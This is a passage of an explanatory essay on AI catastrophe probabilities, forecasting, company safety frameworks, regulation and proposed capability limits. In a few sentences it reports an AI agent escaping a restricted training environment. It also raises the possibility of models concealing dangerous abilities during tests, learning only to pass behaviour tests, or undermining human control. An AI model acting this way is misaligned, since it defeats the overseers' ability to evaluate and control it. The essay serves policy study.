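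Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same, except that it never goes below 1%, so it rates a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times too high. To have a 95% chance of seeing F outscore G, we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

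To see why, call G's floor *ε*. G makes a mistake only when the true probability is below *ε*, which happens in a fraction *ε* of cases. In those cases, the mistake costs G about *ε*/4 on average under the logarithmic score and *ε*²/3 under the Brier score. Averaged over all forecasts, F's advantage is therefore about

*ε* × *ε*/4 = *ε*²/4 (logarithmic) and *ε* × *ε*²/3 = *ε*³/3 (Brier).

With a floor of 1%, these advantages are 0.000025 and 0.0000003, which are hard to distinguish from luck. The effect of luck on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so detecting an advantage half as large takes four times as many forecasts. The number needed is therefore proportional to 1/*ε*⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/*ε*⁶ for the Brier score. If G's floor were 0.1%, detecting the advantage would take about a trillion forecasts under the logarithmic score and a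 million trillion under the Brier score.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that nobody can detect this kind of overestimation from a track record is too strong. The required number of questions is so large partly because F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, chance would affect both equally wherever their forecasts agreed, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. If all the questions concerned events with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. Overestimation would be even easier to detect in someone who kept giving 1% to one-in-a-million events, because if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of 300 such events happened.

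Such a test would be feasible, but it would need far more questions about rare events than the 38 that the tournament has resolved. Even then, skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces that aliens will land within a year.

Hickman suggests using shorter-run questions about AI to judge whose forecasts to trust. If someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, we should trust them less when they dismiss it as hype. This is reasonable for claims about what AI will be able to do. People also differ in their skill at short-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that educated members of the public forecast much less accurately than superforecasters or experts. But we cannot yet tell from short-run accuracy in the tournament whose estimates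 of long-term risk to trust.

### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are inflated. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and their colleagues reinforce the belief. In the AI safety community, giving a high estimate can show commitment. Many forecasters also belong to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about extinction is common. The tournament's incentives could also distort later forecasts. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, so the tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's answers, and future participants may stay close to the medians it published.

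There is some evidence that people overestimate probabilities when asked how likely something is. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied how national security officials judge uncertainty. According to ScienceBlog, the officials' probabilities for opposite statements added up to more than 100%, which suggests that people tend to confirm whatever possibility they are asked about. titotal illustrates another source of error with an imaginary friend who knows little about volcanoes. Asked for the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years, the friend says 5% because a lower number would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

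But titotal also lists biases that could make estimates too low. People tend to expect the future to resemble the present, and some avoid information that might frighten them. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave such biases out because they find them less persuasive and think the burden of proof lies with those who use high estimates to justify restrictions. But placing the burden of proof there doesn't show that the true risk is lower than the estimates.

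They also argue that the logarithmic score encourages high answers, since the penalty is infinite for giving zero probability to something that then happens. A forecaster with a wide range of estimates would therefore report a figure near the top of it. Their own footnote explains more exactly that the score rewards reporting the mean. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01%, the best answer is about 5%. An expected value calculation should use that same figure, just as the driver at the bridge should act on the average risk, so the answer is not inflated for the purpose of a decision.

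### Does uncertainty favor leaving AI alone?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* the risk of extinction. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, Aryeh Englander asked how they can be confident about what would raise that risk if nobody can estimate it. Hickman similarly asks by how much restrictions would raise it.

The essay left its argument for that claim to later work. The following year, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that drastic measures would make things much worse *if* AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet. It called ordinary AI the median outcome but gave no probability. Someone who thinks there is a substantial chance that AI will not be ordinary needs a further argument to accept the claim.

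Another reader at AI Snake Oil borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose we learned that aliens would arrive in 20 years. We would have no reference class and hardly any theory, but nobody would think we didn't need to prepare. The example shows that lacking a probability is not a reason to do nothing. But it assumes the aliens are certain to arrive, whereas people disagree about whether dangerous AI will.

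A different reader raised a problem for both sides. The baseline risk is much less clear for AI than for an asteroid, where it is the risk if nobody tries to deflect it. Companies already work to make their AI systems controllable because customers want that, so it's hard to say what "doing nothing more" about the risk would mean. Two forecasters may give different numbers only because they assume different amounts of ordinary safety work.

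Hickman's broader defense is that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, want policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", a word readers may interpret very differently. Hickman imagines a skeptic who puts the risk at 1 in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The skeptic, who had given this a 1% chance, now estimates the risk at 1 in 1,000. The worried person, who had given it an 80% chance, moves only to 10.2%.

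The skeptic's numbers are inconsistent. By the limit that Carlsmith described, someone who puts the probability at 1 in a million should see at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever raising it to 1 in 1,000, but the skeptic put that chance at 1%. Nobody could have noticed this if the skeptic had called both events "very unlikely". Even guessed numbers make mistakes in reasoning easier to find, but a consistent set of guesses can still be wrong.

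### Probability and confidence

A weather service may give a 50% chance of rain after studying detailed data, and a tourist may give 50% because he has no idea. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish the probability in such cases from the confidence behind it. They divide confidence into three parts:

- how reliable the available evidence is
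- how widely reasonable people disagree
- how much the estimate is likely to change with further study.

Standard decision theory treats the two forecasts of rain alike if someone has to decide now. But many people think a government should not harm anyone without solid evidence, just as a jury should not convict a defendant merely because people like him are often guilty. The case against using AI risk estimates therefore rests more on political ethics than on expected value.

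Two American decisions show how confidence can matter. In 2007, intelligence analysts were virtually certain that a reactor in Syria was part of a weapons program, but they could not find the program's other parts, so they reported low confidence. President George W. Bush decided not to attack. In 2011, estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan included 60% and 95%. President Barack Obama ordered a raid, although the evidence was less reliable and the analysts disagreed more than in the Syrian case. By then, further study was unlikely to settle the question, and bin Laden might leave. The Syrian reactor was still years from producing material for a bomb, so waiting would do little harm.

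Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether officials can use these distinctions. They gave 223 national security professionals short scenarios, such as a proposed raid to free hostages, and varied the three kinds of confidence and the probability that the intelligence was right (for example, that the hostages were really in the compound). Each kind of confidence separately affected how the professionals judged the decisions. A government could therefore ask for assessments of confidence along with a probability.

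Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work and argue that forecasts of extinction from AI do badly on reliability and agreement. The spread of the estimates supports their argument. They do not discuss how much further research would improve the estimates, which affects whether to act now or wait. Waiting is attractive if a year of research would greatly improve the estimates and the danger is decades away. It is much less attractive if the research would change few minds, or if the systems might become hard to control in the meantime.

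### When a range is good enough

Giving a range is one way to be honest about weak evidence. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6, and could be as high as 4 in 6 if all the unseen sides have stars. Lohn recommends reporting both the support a claim already has, called its *belief*, and the highest probability the evidence allows, called its *plausibility*.

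A range of probabilities may be enough to make a decision. Suppose we are comparing two hypothetical policies, and people's credences in an AI catastrophe that kills everyone range from 0.1% to 10%. The loss is 82 quadrillion dollars, as in the earlier examples.

| | Safety program | Worldwide limits on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 billion dollars | 82 trillion dollars |
| Assumed share of the risk removed | 1% | 10% |
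| Expected benefit if the baseline risk is 0.1% | 820 billion dollars | 8.2 trillion dollars |
| Expected benefit if the baseline risk is 10% | 82 trillion dollars | 820 trillion dollars |
| Baseline risk at which the policy breaks even | 1 in 82,000 | 1 in 100 |

Anyone whose estimate falls within the range should support the safety program if they accept the assumed reduction. The skeptic at 0.1% and the worried person at 10% can disagree about the risk without holding up the decision. The unreliability of the estimates matters a great deal for the worldwide limits, because their break-even point of 1% lies inside the range. At 0.1%, the limits cost ten times what they are worth, while at 10% they are worth ten times their cost.

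The assumed reductions in risk are as uncertain as the baseline risk. If there is only a 1 in 100 chance that the safety program works as described, and it otherwise achieves nothing, its break-even point rises to 0.12%, just inside the range. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that limits on development would raise the risk, no baseline risk could justify such limits on these grounds, and a higher baseline might even make them worse.

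Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore strongest against burdensome restrictions that depend on a particular probability estimate, and much weaker against precautions that impose little burden. They favor policies that suit a wide range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Englander would add that such policies should also work well if the risk is high.

### Can evidence narrow the range?

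Whether these probabilities are reliable enough to guide policy depends on what people disagree about. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted in December 2025) used language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. It compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find the disagreements that underlie the others. About 40% of these underlying disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26% concerned forecasts, 19% concerned present facts and 11% concerned values.

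The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many good AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks a failure would leave no second chance.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and the language models had to fill in unstated premises for about three-quarters of the conclusions. But the adversarial collaboration between worried and skeptical forecasters also found that the dispute was mainly about how the world works. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that there is no agreed theory. It also gives some reason to hope that research could narrow the disagreement, because better evidence can change people's views about causes more easily than it can change their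 values.

Kapoor and Narayanan now want to collect some of that evidence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) announced a research organization that will study the effects of advanced AI. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They still give no probability of catastrophe, but they plan to test frequently whether AI can automate AI research, as many forecasts of explosive progress assume. In early results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

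Such tests can show whether capabilities are arriving gradually, as LeCun expects. They are less useful for judging whether people could recover from losing control of an AI system, because nobody can safely run that experiment at full scale. Researchers can study smaller failures, but they would have to argue that a much more capable system would fail in a similar way.

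## What do AI developers and governments use to decide when to act?

Few rules for the most advanced AI systems state what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. Most rely on capability thresholds, which require a developer to add safeguards once its system reaches a certain level of ability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate precautions. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. But companies can test for capability before anything goes wrong.

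### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a typical company policy, covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI's Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore*. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can identify a causal route to severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

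A model reaches the "high" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can meaningfully help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes one demanding way to test for this. Novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates shows how much the model helps.

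If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. An internal group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. At a higher threshold, where a model could help experts create new kinds of weapon, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. In July 2025, OpenAI applied the "high" safeguards for biology to its ChatGPT agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do severe harm.

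The test replaces one uncertain step, whether the model would help an attacker, with a measurement. It leaves out how many people will try. Suppose novices succeed 10% of the time without the model and 30% of the time with it. If the simulation is realistic, the number of extra successful attacks per year is

attempts per year × (0.30 − 0.10).

That is 0.002 a year if there is one serious attempt per century, and 1 a year if there are five attempts per year. The same test result is compatible with risks that differ by a factor of 500, and the framework does not require anyone to say which is closer to the truth.

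Risk is even harder to measure when the danger comes from the AI system itself. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on tests of good behavior, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

### What reviewers found

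*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

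Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Most also avoided committing to important actions, saying for example that they "may consider" a pause in development. This makes it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

The scores measure what companies promise in their documents, which may be more or less than what they do. The benchmark comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers, who assume that AI companies should offer assurances like those in older industries. But the finding on risk tolerance depends little on the weighting, because it applies to all 12 companies.

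In established risk management, organizations set criteria for acceptable risk before they analyze the risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that emerging safety practices for advanced AI often depart from these established methods and may even undermine them. They also report that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Their review separates problems that need more science from problems where people agree on what to do but have not done it. Estimating a missing probability may require more science, but a company could state its risk tolerance today.

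### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Computing power is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, so regulators mainly use the threshold to decide which models to examine. Companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice. The code requires them to assess the risks and define their own criteria for accepting them, but it does not set a maximum probability of catastrophe.

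California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Since the fine depends on what the company promised, a vague framework is safer for the company than a precise one. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but it gives no figure for "material".

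The United States had no binding federal AI law as of early 2026 (Levy and Perl, *Bounding the Black Box*, 2026). Companies later agreed with the White House to establish safety standards and best practices, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

### More dangerous than what?

Developers often judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds compared with some baseline. Raman and colleagues recommend using an appropriate baseline to decide whether an increase in risk is "minimal" or "substantial". The choice of baseline can determine the answer. In this invented example, novices with a new model succeed in 6% of their attempts to make a weapon.

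| Baseline | Success rate without the new model | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 1% | 5 points |
| Today's internet and freely available models | 3% | 3 points |
| The best rival model | 5.5% | 0.5 points |

If a company counts 2 points as substantial, the model needs safeguards under the first two baselines and none under the third.

Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. The problem is the same as with the two farm chemicals. If ten companies in turn each release a model with a success rate half a percentage point above the previous best, the rate climbs from 1% to 6%, even though no company has made a substantial difference.

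The comparison with rivals still matters for some decisions. If an equally capable model is already available, a company that withholds its own does little to protect the public. A regulator who can bind every company should use an older baseline, because a common rule could prevent the whole increase in risk. OpenAI's framework uses both approaches. It compares the help a model gives novices with what the tools of 2021 offered, but the company may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

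### Could regulators set a number?

Levy and Perl want public authorities to set a maximum failure rate for an AI system and specify the conditions in which it must hold. Engineers would then test whether the system meets it. They base this proposal on aviation's one-in-a-billion limit.

A public numerical limit on risk separates the political question of how much risk to accept from the technical question of how much there is, and it lets anyone see if an authority later relaxes the limit. Companies that never state a limit still choose one implicitly when they decide that their safeguards are good enough.

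Very low failure rates are hard to verify by testing. Showing with 99% assurance that a system fails less than once in a billion trials would take about 4.6 billion trials without a failure, according to Mantel and Bryan's formula. Levy and Perl use a statistical shortcut. They make many small random changes to an input, such as a camera image, and record how confident the system is in its most likely wrong answer. They then fit a bell curve to those confidence levels and calculate the chance that one will exceed a limit.

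Suppose this confidence averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a failure occurs above 40%. That limit is six standard deviations above the average, so on a bell curve the probability of failure is about 1 in a billion. A modest number of trials is enough to estimate the average and the standard deviation. But no one has observed the extreme cases, so the result depends on assuming that the curve keeps the same shape far beyond the data. Mantel and Bryan relied on the same kind of assumption when they extrapolated from mice. The method came within 1% of the exact answer on small networks where researchers could calculate it. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell curve does not fit every kind of system or input.

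The approach has been demonstrated on automatic braking, and it suits tasks like this, where the inputs are fairly predictable and a failure is easy to recognize. It does not cover malicious attacks. People who want to build a weapon keep rewording their questions until one works, rather than changing them at random, so a failure rate of 1 in a million under random changes may offer little protection.

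A limit on the probability of a catastrophe would also have to account for what attackers, companies and governments do. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or novel disasters may only give a very broad range. If experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, a regulator can't apply a legal limit of 1% until somebody decides whose estimate to use, and a company would have a strong incentive to prefer the lowest. Raman and colleagues favor "good, not perfect" thresholds with generous safety margins. For instance, a regulator could require safeguards once a model gives novices half the amount of help judged intolerable.

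### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, written by about 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and first published in full in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared and make some harms impossible to prevent, especially if AI improves in sudden leaps.

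One response is to choose policies that make sense at any estimate of the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) makes a similar argument about resilience, saying that society will need something like the software, standards and emergency teams that protect the internet, whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or develops into superintelligence at unprecedented speed. Such measures are easy to defend but may not be enough, because a policy modest enough to make sense to someone who puts the risk at 0.1% may remove only a small part of a 10% risk.

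Another response is to agree in advance on what to do if certain evidence appears. Capability thresholds work this way when companies apply them strictly. In the version that Stelling and colleagues recommend, a company that measures a given danger must provide a set level of protection, or pause if it can't. Suppose a pause would cost $50 billion. A skeptic who sees a 1% chance that a model will ever reach the threshold expects the commitment to cost $500 million. A worried colleague who sees an 80% chance expects it to cost $40 billion, but also thinks the commitment will probably be needed. Both can sign it without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe.

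The commitment works only if people can recognize the evidence before the harm occurs. Stelling and colleagues mention that an AI system might conceal a dangerous ability during tests. Companies have also revised their frameworks, in some cases weakening them without clearly explaining why.

The tests are also becoming less useful for ruling out danger. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that companies justify releasing models partly by placing an upper bound on the risk. A model that fails an easy version of a dangerous task probably can't do the hard one. Once models pass the easy version, companies can no longer make that argument, although passing does not prove that the models are dangerous. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI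 research are becoming harder to measure.

### Making developers show that the next step is safe

When tests can no longer show that a model is harmless, it matters who has the burden of proof. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it has adequate safeguards. The developer would then have the burden of proof, as the maker of a new food additive does.

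Food law also has a standard of proof, which the proposal does not have yet. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if a company did not. Without a standard, "adequate" may come to mean whatever the leading company already has.

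OpenAI suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed this measure eight days earlier, as the company's chief scientist. A model reads a text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. If it gave the actual tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, its loss is

−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*) ÷ *n*,

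and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower is better. OpenAI's loss on a set of its own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which is what a model would score if it gave every correct token a 37% chance. Models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76, equivalent to 47%.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He expects current methods of checking models' behavior to get worse by then, and wants companies to stop at a first limit until they have better methods. His forecast goes beyond mere possibility, since earlier falls in loss did bring new abilities, but it includes no probability that the next abilities will be dangerous. As Yudkowsky remarked in a reply quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear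 at which score.

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the losses of his company's models and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a basis for limits. Loss measures only the first stage of training. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers, which can make it much more capable without changing the original model's loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. Kaplan warned that limits based on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

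Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.60, and only the second has crossed a limit of 0.70. Dividing by the number of letters instead would solve this problem, but scores would still be hard to compare because each company tests its models on its own private code.

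OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed down without a common limit or a published probability. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a restricted training environment. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. These measures are modest compared with a permanent halt, so a fairly small reduction in risk could justify them. But they are voluntary, and each company chose its own trigger.

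Any shared limit would need outside checks. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. It also plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

An earlier assessment shows how much the public might learn from this. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the research group METR examined confidential evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders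 could not judge whether METR had interpreted it correctly.
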